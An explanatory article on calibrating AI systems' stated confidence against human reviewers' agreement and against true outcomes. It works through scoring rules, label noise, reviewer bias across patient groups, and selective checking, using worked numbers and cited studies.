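# Calibrating AI confidence to reviewers' agreement instead of the truth

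## Calibration, and what confidence can be scored against

An AI system that answers a question can also state its confidence, the probability that the answer is right. Suppose an assistant does this for 1,000 questions, and a human reviewer marks each answer "agree" or "disagree". We can then check the stated confidence against the reviewer's marks or against the facts. The marks are available as soon as the reviewer finishes, but the facts may not be known for years, if ever.

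Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the scored event happens, so the event must always be named. Under the usual definition in machine learning, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Here the event is "the answer was right". The same calculation works if the event is "a reviewer agreed", but a model that passes that test is only agreement-calibrated. Its 80% means that a reviewer will agree eight times in ten. Some invented figures for the 1,000 questions show how the rate of agreement can differ from the rate of correct answers.

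| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 460 (92%) | 475 (95%) |
| 80% | 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) |
| 60% | 400 | 220 (55%) | 240 (60%) |

In the middle row, the assistant gave 100 answers at 80% confidence and 70 were right, a gap of 10 points. A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with stated confidence along the bottom and observed frequency up the side. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average absolute gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Here the gaps are 3, 10 and 5 points and the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the ECE is 4.5 points. The same stated confidences have an ECE of zero when scored against the reviewer's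 marks.

Real confidences rarely take only three values, so the analyst has to sort them into bins, and the ECE depends on the bins chosen. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through nine predictions of "cat", "dog" or "toad" and gets an ECE of 0.104 with five equal bins. With ten equal bins, the ECE is 0.18, or 0.24 if the single prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the higher of the two bins it sits between. The ECE is more stable in large samples, but more data does not fix a more basic problem. A classifier that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The assistant above was right on 750 questions out of 1,000, so it could have brought its ECE against the truth down to zero by saying "75%" every time, but then nobody could have used its confidence to tell a good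 answer from a bad one.

### Proper scoring rules and recalibration

The Brier score does penalise that kind of emptiness. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, averaged over all cases. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasters, who he feared would otherwise end up "playing the system", that is, issuing the forecast that scored best instead of the one they believed. In his worked example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which did something to separate the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double those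 of the one-event version used here.)

The score discourages gaming for a reason that takes two lines of algebra. Let the scored event happen with probability q, and let the model report p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the best report is the true probability of the event. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) covers the general case, in which the forecaster's reward depends on the forecast and the event that occurs. The rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast earns the highest expected reward.

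That definition doesn't specify the event. In the middle row of the table, q is 0.7 if the event is "the answer was right" and 0.8 if it is "the reviewer agreed". When reports are scored against the truth, the average penalty is 0.22 for reporting 80% and 0.21 for reporting 70%. When they are scored against the reviewer's agreement, it is 0.16 for 80% and 0.17 for 70%. An assistant trained on the second score learns to say 80%, which is honest under the scoring rule because it is the true probability of the event the trainer chose.

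Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's confidence to fit a set of labelled examples, has the same dependence. Brier recommended something similar when he told a forecaster to "adjust his scale" after comparing forecast and observed frequencies. The most common method today is temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores, called logits, by one number T before the classifier converts them into probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split. Guo and colleagues choose T using labelled examples held out from training, which cut the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

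Some models need a much larger correction than others. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, found every general-purpose model it tested substantially overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. For a two-way decision, a temperature of 2.7 lowers a stated confidence of 99% to about 85%, and 9.0 lowers it to about 62%. The correction doesn't change the models' decisions or the ranking of items by confidence, so it cannot help a model that is most confident where it is most often wrong.

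Recalibration also cannot supply a standard of correctness that the labels lack. Fitting the assistant's confidence to the "right" column will move its 80% towards 70%, but fitting it to the "agreed" column will change nothing, because its confidence already matches that column.

### Four targets

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers often don't specify what confidence is scored against. In a typical explanation of calibration, an event given 70% should occur 70% of the time, but "event" can mean that the model's answer was correct or that people chose a certain label. In practice, researchers mostly use four targets.

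Suppose ten reviewers look at a blurred photograph of a dog. Six call it a cat, three a dog and one a toad. A model answers "cat". If the model had known the votes and the true label, its ideal confidence in that answer would have been 0% if the target is the true label, 60% if it is the verdict of one reviewer picked at random, and 100% if it is the panel's majority verdict. If the target is the vote share, the model should have assigned 60% to cat, 30% to dog and 10% to toad.

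An *outcome* is the fact that settles whether the answer was right, established independently of the reviewers' opinion, such as a biopsy result or whether an implant came loose. Test questions with known answers serve the same purpose. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from early 2026 or earlier. They confirmed the answers by computation or from primary sources and scored the models' stated confidence by the Brier score. The best two models scored 0.103. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 it would get by picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence each time. No reviewer's opinion enters the score, so a model can't improve it by pleasing reviewers.

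*One reviewer's verdict* is the easiest target to obtain. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a language model judge rated its confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared its choices with those of human annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators 92.8% of the time when its confidence was 5, but no more often than chance when it was 2 or 3. This is evidence that the top rating helps predict what annotators will say, but it doesn't test calibration because the ratings aren't probabilities.

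A panel's majority vote reduces the influence of individual reviewers' quirks. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses that majority as the target for judge models that choose the better of two responses, and defines confidence as the chance that humans would agree with the judge. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses with human preferences, GPT-4-turbo matched the majority 72.4% of the time, but it was badly overconfident that people would agree with it, and the probabilities it assigned to its own choices had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.217. Jung and colleagues reduced the ECE to 0.095 by showing the model sample choices from five annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaging the results. Most of that gain remained when they replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips, which gave an ECE of 0.113, so the averaging seems to have helped more than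 imitating annotators did. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem and plots the human–model agreement rate against confidence, which is in effect a reliability diagram. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement did not always rise with confidence.

Medicine also relies on panels when no single test settles a diagnosis. Several experts review the patient's records and agree on a best estimate. *The LEADING guideline*, a reporting standard for such panels, notes that researchers often use these estimates to evaluate the accuracy of diagnostic measures. A study's reference standard is whatever it uses as the correct answer, whether a biopsy or a panel's opinion. A paper that reports good calibration "against the reference standard" could therefore mean either.

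*The vote share* is the fraction of reviewers who chose each label. It suits questions on which reasonable people differ. With the other three targets, each answer either matches the target or doesn't, so calibration can only be measured over a group of answers. A vote share is itself a set of proportions, so an analyst can compare it with the model's probabilities one item at a time. Pavlovic calls this a stricter definition for that reason, and notes that it requires many annotations for every item.

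### Why agreement stands in for outcomes

Brier's colleagues forecast rain for six-hour periods, so he could check each forecast the same day. Few users of AI can check predictions so easily. The reporting guideline for AI in orthopaedics by Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues (2026), *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, recommends that researchers state and justify the length of follow-up, because the risk of many orthopaedic outcomes changes over time. It may take years before anyone can score a model's prediction of how long an implant will last. Other outcomes are hard to obtain. A biopsy needs a procedure, and doctors do not order one for every patient whom a model classifies as healthy. In other cases, no later event will reveal the answer, such as which of two summaries was better or how a patient would have fared under the treatment that the doctor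 did not choose.

A reviewer's verdict is available in all these cases, usually within minutes, but even that can be too slow. Jung and colleagues consider a million pairs of responses, more than people could practically annotate. They collect human verdicts on a small sample and use them to decide when to trust the model on the rest. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee of agreement with humans, as stated in the paper's subtitle.

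### Blind and shown review

There are two ways to collect agreement. In blind review, the reviewer answers the question without seeing the model's answer, and someone compares the two afterwards. In shown review, the reviewer sees the model's answer and accepts or rejects it. The assistant's reviewer, who marked answers "agree" or "disagree", was doing shown review.

Shown review is quicker, and it may be the only practical choice for long free-form answers, since two people rarely write the same paragraph. Blind review keeps the model's answer from influencing the verdict. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat the sides in international conflicts, used blind review to check two judge models. Annotators scored 50 pairs of texts without seeing any model's assessment. Both judges agreed with each annotator less than the annotators agreed with each other, by 0.25 and 0.42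 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect. Agreement between annotators provides a baseline for the model's agreement rate.

Researchers who assess medical tests have long treated this difference as a matter of validity. QUADAS-2, their standard checklist for bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes the question of whether the people who read the reference standard knew the result of the test under study. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, adapted the question to AI and rated a study's reference standard at high risk of bias if annotators could see the model's output, which was enough on its own. *Less is more*, a review of tests for leaks after bowel surgery, reworded the question so that a study also passes if its reference standard was a clinical outcome.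 This exemption makes sense because knowing the test result can sway someone who is reading a scan but cannot cause a leak.

Showing reviewers a suggested answer can prevent mistakes as well as cause them. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes a 1993 experiment in which some annotators labelled parts of speech from scratch and others corrected a program's output. Those who corrected the output agreed with each other more, and their labels also matched an independent annotation more closely.

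Three quantities determine the overall rate at which a reviewer agrees with the model. True accuracy, m, is the probability that the model's answer is right, among answers of a given kind. Agreement when right, t, is the probability that the reviewer agrees with a right answer. Agreement when wrong, f, is the probability that the reviewer agrees with a wrong one. Suppose that in the middle row of the table the reviewer accepted 65 of the 70 right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Then m is 0.7, t is about 0.93 and f is 0.5, and the reviewer agreed with 80 of the 100 answers.

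What t and f stand for depends on how agreement is collected. In shown review, f is the chance that a reviewer misses a mistake in the answer they are shown. In blind review, it is the chance that a reviewer independently makes the same mistake as the model. That chance may be tiny on a question with hundreds of possible answers, unless the mistake is a natural one. On a yes-or-no question, if the model is wrong, every blind reviewer who is also wrong agrees with it.

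## What agreement-calibrated confidence measures

A reviewer's agreements include both right answers and wrong answers that the reviewer took to be right. The accepted right answers make up a share mt of all answers, and the accepted wrong ones a share (1 − m)f. The overall rate of agreement, q, is therefore

q = mt + (1 − m)f = f + (t − f)m.

The formula gives the observed agreement rate of 0.8 for the middle row of the earlier table. Rogan and Gladen used the same relation in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that mark other models' answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) extend their version to human checkers who make mistakes.

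Under a proper scoring rule, a model scored on agreement does best by reporting q. If it reported a perfect estimate of m instead, its expected Brier loss would be higher by (q − m)². The model doesn't need to be told t and f, because training on the reviewer's marks pushes its confidence towards q.

Suppose a reviewer who sees the model's answers accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. (The rates are invented.)

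| True accuracy (m) | Agreement rate (q) | q − m, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | +40 |
| 20% | 51% | +31 |
| 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 |
| 70% | 78.5% | +8.5 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

The model's confidence now has to fall between f and t, here 40% and 95%. An answer that is certainly wrong still gets 40%, because this reviewer would accept it that often. Each extra 10 points of true accuracy adds only 5.5 points of confidence.

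The last column changes sign near the bottom. Subtracting m from q shows why:

q − m = (1 − m)f − m(1 − t).

The model's confidence minus its accuracy equals the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. The two shares are equal when accuracy is m = f/(1 − t + f), which is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. The model is overconfident when its accuracy is lower than that and underconfident when it is higher. If its answers are right about 89% of the time overall, its average confidence will equal its average accuracy, even though it overstates its chances on hard questions and understates them on easy ones.

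The crossing point depends on how often the reviewer accepts right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues use a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which puts the crossing point at 0.75. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones when it judged other models' answers to MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Those rates put the crossing point at about 0.72. GPT-5.5 is not a human reviewer, but its rates suggest that an f of 0.40 is plausible.

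A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of the gap between t and f. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark, GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. A reviewer who accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, with t and f both equal to 1. The formula then gives q = 1 whatever the true accuracy, so the marks carry no information. Choi and colleagues warn about such judges, which look accurate mainly because the model they are judging is usually right.

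### What goes wrong at a threshold

If t is larger than f and both stay the same across answers, a higher m always means a higher q. Agreement-calibrated confidence then ranks answers correctly, and someone who only wants to check the least certain tenth of them loses nothing. (*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the formula also holds when the error rates differ from one input to the next. In that case the ranking can fail too, for instance when reviewers are more lenient towards one group of answers than another.)

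The trouble starts when someone acts on the number itself. Suppose an operator gains one unit from each right answer that goes out unchecked and loses three from each wrong one. Releasing an answer breaks even when it has a 75% chance of being right, so the operator releases everything with a stated confidence of 75% or more. Under the invented rates, 75% agreement corresponds to a true accuracy of

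m = (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.64.

Of every 100 answers exactly at the threshold, about 64 are correct and 36 are wrong. The operator gains 64 units on the correct answers and loses 108 on the wrong ones, a net loss of 44 on answers that should have broken even. The threshold should have been about 81%, but the operator can't calculate that without knowing t and f. The model's calibration plot doesn't show the problem either, because it lies exactly on the diagonal when plotted against the reviewer's marks.

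### Models that are better than their reviewers

Lenient reviewers mostly inflate confidence. Blind reviewers can do the opposite, and the effect is largest for very good models.

Suppose blind reviewers answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. They then agree with the model's right answers 80% of the time (t = 0.8) and with its wrong answers 20% of the time (f = 0.2). If the model is right with probability m, the chance that a reviewer agrees with it is q = 0.2 + 0.6m. So if the model is right 99% of the time, reviewers will agree with it about 79% of the time.

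If this model states 99% confidence, its expected Brier score against the reviewers' verdicts is 0.202. Stating 79% would improve that score to 0.164, but would make its score against the truth about five times worse, moving it from 0.010 to 0.048. In this case, confidence calibrated to the reviewers equals confidence calibrated to the truth at 50% and is lower above that. A model that picks the likelier of two answers always gives its choice at least a 50% chance, so its confidence comes out too low. The shortfall grows as the model improves, from 4 points at 60% accuracy to almost 20 at 99%.

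A model that was always right would agree with these reviewers, who are right 80% of the time, only 80% of the time. A model could agree with them more often only by sharing some of their mistakes. If a model copied one reviewer's verdicts exactly, it would be right 80% of the time, but ranking models by their agreement with that reviewer would put it above a model that is right 99% of the time.

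*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller speaking Tamil has finished a turn, estimates this ceiling. Its labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a model could score much higher only by matching labelling errors. The estimate is rough because it is based on 197 clips checked by one listener, who got three of them wrong. The best model scored 86.13%, well below the ceiling.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives an assumption under which a model's rate of agreement with reviewers is a lower limit on its accuracy. The assumption is that on the items the reviewers get wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For yes-or-no questions, this means the model is above the crossing point. The assumption is reasonable for the 99% model and the blind reviewers, but it would fail for most answers in the example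 with the lenient reviewer.

Xu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on reviewers' accuracy from how often the reviewers agree with each other. If two reviewers are equally accurate, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate. Two of the blind reviewers agree on 68% of questions, so neither can be right more than about 82% of the time. If a model agrees with a panel's combined verdict more often than that, it must be more accurate than the average reviewer. According to Xu and colleagues, several models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another had probably passed this test by 2021. The test can show that a model is more accurate than its reviewers, but it can't be used to correct the model's confidence, because it gives only a minimum for the model's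 accuracy.

### More labels and more reviewers

Collecting more marks makes the estimate of q more precise but does not bring q closer to m. With the lenient reviewer and a true accuracy of 70%, 100 marks would give an agreement rate of 78.5%, with a standard error of about 4 points. With 10,000 marks, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the estimate is still centred on 78.5%. A larger sample can make matters worse in practice, because the narrower error bar makes the wrong number look more convincing.

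Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove that combining reviewers does not generally remove the error either. Any fixed way of combining the reviewers' verdicts, such as an average or a majority vote, behaves like a single reviewer, so the same formula applies with new values of t and f. Calibration to the combined verdict equals calibration to the truth at every level of accuracy only if the new t is 1 and the new f is 0, which means the panel never errs. Hanada and Futami also found that recalibrating a model to match reviewers' labels can make its true calibration worse.

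A panel can come close to that. In one of Hanada and Futami's simulations, three annotators each wrongly label between 8% and 18% of negative cases as positive and miss between 6% and 16% of positive ones. If their mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly labels only about 4% of negative cases as positive and misses about 3% of positive ones, because at least two annotators must mislabel the same case for the majority to be wrong.

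Whether a vote helps depends on how often each reviewer errs. The table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. The middle columns give the chance that the majority accepts a wrong answer when each reviewer accepts 40% or 60% of wrong answers. The last column uses the earlier example of blind reviewers who are right 80% of the time and a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Reviewers | Majority accepts a wrong answer (each accepts 40%) | Majority accepts a wrong answer (each accepts 60%) | Majority agrees with the 99% model |
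|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 79% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 89% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 97% |

A majority vote of nine blind reviewers nearly removes the penalty for being better than any one of them, but nine lenient reviewers still pass more than a quarter of the wrong answers. If most reviewers fall for a mistake, voting makes the mistake more likely to survive. The Condorcet jury theorem, the classical result behind majority voting, requires each voter to be right more often than not. Here, that means each reviewer must reject wrong answers more often than not, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time overall may not do so.

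The theorem also requires independent votes. Reviewers' votes often aren't independent, because whatever misled one reviewer can also mislead the next. Six of the ten people who looked at the blurred photograph of a dog called it a cat, and there is no reason to think another hundred would have done better.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared mistakes can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Nine language models from seven model families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. It was actually 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

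A panel of k judges has the equivalent of k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In this experiment φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised that number above about 2.6.

Kohli's judges were language models, and human annotators did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. Kohli also counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so mistakes that most of those annotators shared would not have counted as mistakes. The study is good evidence that a panel can be much less informative than its size suggests, but it does not measure how often panels are right.

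### Training on imperfect labels

The same arithmetic applies when the model itself is trained on imperfect labels. Olmin and Lindsten (2022) proved in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that the resulting confidence is miscalibrated even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

They assume that each label is wrong with probability ω, which can vary from input to input, and that wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes. The true label must remain the likeliest one. With two classes, a class whose true probability is g then appears in the labels with probability

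g̃ = ω + (1 − 2ω)g.

This is the agreement formula with t = 1 − ω and f = ω. A strictly proper loss makes g̃ the target of training. Since g̃ rises with g, the more likely class stays the same, and the ideal model makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels. But g is above one half for the more likely class, so g̃ is smaller than g if any labels are wrong.

When this model states, say, 70% for its preferred class, the true probability of that class is at least 70%, and higher wherever there was noise. Across all such inputs, the model must therefore be right more than 70% of the time, so it isn't calibrated. If a fifth of the labels are wrong throughout, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 83% of the time.

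In a small demonstration, Olmin and Lindsten trained two neural networks to tell apart points from two circles, one on clean labels and the other on data with 20% of the labels flipped. On clean test data, the second network was almost as accurate as the first (98.4% against 99.2%), but its predictions were visibly less certain. Someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the noise did almost no harm.

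Several loss functions are designed to ignore label noise, and they do protect accuracy, but Olmin and Lindsten show that none of them can be strictly proper. A strictly proper loss is minimized only by the probabilities of the labels used in training, and noise changes those probabilities. Mean absolute error, for example, is robust to label noise, but with two classes the ideal model under it gives a probability of either 0% or 100%, which is badly overconfident on any question with real uncertainty.

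The proof covers noise that is spread evenly across the wrong classes. This noise always makes a model underconfident in its top answer. The lenient reviewer's errors are uneven, so training on that reviewer's marks can make the model overconfident instead.

A November 2026 experiment shows the effect in a working system. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model that reads a message and chooses from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's complaint. They corrupted some of the 2,818 training labels and tested each version of the model on 1,065 items with unaltered labels. In most runs they replaced labels with other options at random, but in one they always used the option that clean models most often confused with the original.

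| Corrupted training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy, in points | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20%, confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

The clean model was overconfident, and every noisy version was underconfident. With 10% of the labels corrupted, accuracy barely changed, but mean confidence fell from about 93% to 82%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy went from positive to negative and ended at a similar size. The ECE averages absolute gaps, so it treats a model that is 5 points underconfident much like one that is 5 points overconfident. It even improved slightly, from 7.0% to 6.4%, but only because the clean model had started out overconfident. Reporting the signed gap next to the ECE would have shown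 the shift to underconfidence.

At 20% corruption, mean confidence was about the same in the runs with random and confusable errors, at 71% and 72%. The confusable run was less underconfident almost entirely because its accuracy was lower. This is another reason not to read a small calibration gap as a sign of good labels.

Khan and Misri trained each noisy version only once, so the exact figures could change with another run. The direction is more certain, because all four noisy runs moved the same way and the gap widened steadily as random noise increased. Laya's training procedure ends with temperature scaling on a held-back slice of the training data. In the noisy runs, that slice also contained wrong labels, so Khan and Misri cannot say how much of the underconfidence came from training the model on partly wrong labels and how much from recalibrating it on them.

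The experiment also provides no direct evidence about human reviewers. A language model wrote the messages and their labels, and the test items came from the same source. Human annotators' mistakes depend on the item they are labeling, and neither kind of artificial noise reproduces this dependence.

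## How reviewers' biases enter the confidence score

Reviewers rarely make mistakes at the same rate on everything they check. They may know one kind of case better than another, or hold one group of people to a stricter standard. Either way, t and f differ between groups, so two answers that are equally likely to be right can get different confidence scores.

Suppose a model answers questions about patients from two groups, A and B, and is right 70% of the time for both. Suppose also that reviewers accept 95% of its right answers in both groups, but accept 20% of its wrong answers about group A and 60% of those about group B, perhaps because they know less about the illnesses common in group B. The reviewers agree with 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5% of the answers about group A and 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 84.5% of those about group B. A model that learns from their verdicts and can tell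 the groups apart will state those two figures as its confidence.

The 12-point difference comes entirely from the reviewers. When t is the same for both groups, the difference equals (1 − m) times the difference in f, so it is largest where the model is least accurate. It would be 4 points if the model were right 90% of the time and 28 points if it were right 30% of the time.

The bias also distorts the ranking of answers. An answer about group A must be 86% likely to be right to get the same confidence as an answer about group B that is 70% likely to be right. If a clinic releases every answer with a confidence above 80% and has someone check the rest, it will check the typical answer about group A and release the typical answer about group B. Answers about both groups are wrong 30 times in 100, but the clinic skips the check for the group whose errors its reviewers had tended to miss.

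A difference in t also matters. If reviewers accepted only 75% of the right answers about one group, their agreement rate for that group would drop by 14 points. This effect occurs when a model correctly passes a harmless post and moderators reject its decision because they mistake the post's dialect for abuse. The rates can also differ between reviewers, so a strict clinician and a lenient one can give the same model different calibration curves.

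### Auditing each group with the same verdicts

An auditor who suspects that the reviewers are biased will probably check calibration separately for each group. If the auditor uses the same reviewers' verdicts, the model will pass this check even if the bias is real.

| Group | Stated confidence | Reviewers agreed | Answers right | Gap the auditor finds | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70% | 0 points | 2.5 points |
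| B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 70% | 0 points | 14.5 points |

The auditor compares the model's confidence with q, and training has already made the two equal. The auditor can't tell from the verdicts whether reviewers are lenient towards answers about group B or the model is more accurate on that group. If the model were right about group B 86% of the time, reviewers who were as strict with group B as with group A would also agree 84.5% of the time.

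This kind of audit can even do harm. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the model can't tell them apart. Its confidence will be 78.5% for both, which is 8.5 points too high. The auditor, however, will find it 6 points overconfident for group A and 6 points underconfident for group B. If the developer then recalibrates each group to its own verdicts, confidence will fall to 72.5% for group A and rise to 84.5% for group B, creating a disparity that did not exist before.

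Bad labels can also make a model look worse for one group than it is. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites high rates of labelling errors in standard chest X-ray datasets, with the highest rates among the oldest patients. Random label errors raise a model's measured error even if its real performance is unchanged. An auditor could therefore conclude that the model does badly on older patients when the errors are in those patients' labels.

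*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that dataset creators describe how they generated their labels and highlight those at high risk of bias, such as labels that depended on individuals' discretion. An auditor can use this information to identify labels that may be biased, but needs a standard that the reviewers didn't set to measure how large f is for each group.

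### A test with patients' own reports

Research on knee pain provides such a standard. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, usually on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The scale dates from 1957, and Obermeyer points out in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more, or the grades miss some of the damage.

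Obermeyer and four colleagues tested the second explanation in a 2021 study. They trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' readings as a secondary task. Their data covered 4,172 patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, with 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit. They set aside 1,295 of the patients for the final test.

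Patients reported pain on a 100-point scale, and Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers calculated how much of this gap remained after adjusting for severity, measured first by the radiologists' grades and then by the network's score. They did the same for the pain gaps by income and education.

| Gap in reported pain | Size, in points | Share explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the network |
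|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The radiologists' grades explained 9% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while the interval for the network was 33% to 56%. A model that reproduced the grades perfectly would also have explained only 9%. Adding more radiologists would not have helped much, because they would all have applied the same scale.

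The choice of standard could affect treatment. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for replacement surgery if it has both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. With the radiologists' grades, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. With the network's score, 22% did, although the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same. The researchers called this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide.

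The main result held up when the researchers trained the network at four of the five recruitment sites and tested it at the fifth. On average, it explained 31% of the racial gap in pain at the new site, compared with 7% for the grades. The network could also have learned to recognize race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis, but its score still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education. They also trained a version without any Black patients, so that it could not learn a link between race and pain. This version explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on diverse samples of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grades.

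Whether reported pain counts as an outcome depends on the question. A patient's report is about the best evidence available of how much the knee hurts, and it doesn't depend on the radiologist's opinion. It is weaker evidence of how damaged the joint is, because other things also affect pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) points out that the researchers assume, without giving a causal explanation, that the disparity originates inside the knee.

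Obermeyer and his colleagues showed that X-rays contain information about pain that the grades leave out, and that leaving it out hides more of Black patients' pain than of other patients'. Obermeyer also argues that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, the pain must be in the knee. His co-author Jure Leskovec says in *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee". That goes further than the evidence. Heavy physical work, for example, could leave marks on the joint and also cause pain in other ways. More than half of the racial gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the network's score, and the score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades. The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using.

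They noted that their findings needed validation in other populations. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, found the same mismatch in records from Emory, a large American health system. They sorted 20,030 patients into three clusters by age, X-ray severity, pain and other illnesses. In one cluster, patients had far more pain than their X-rays would suggest, and 54% of them were Black, compared with 39% of all the patients. But the severity grades in these records came from a machine-learning model, and they did not train a network on reported pain. Their study supports the claim that severity grades match pain less well for Black patients, but it doesn't test whether X-rays could account for the difference.

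### Cases that nobody checks

The knee researchers had a pain score for every X-ray they analysed. Most deployed systems have verdicts only for the cases someone chose to check, and that choice can distort calibration even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 70% confidence and 700 are right. Its reviewers never make mistakes, but they only check answers that look odd to them, which include 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. They therefore check 180 wrong answers and 140 right ones, so 44% of the checked answers are right. A developer who recalibrated the model on these verdicts would lower its confidence from a correct 70% to 44%. Choosing answers at random, or by the model's stated confidence alone, would avoid this problem because the checked answers at each confidence level would be typical of that level.

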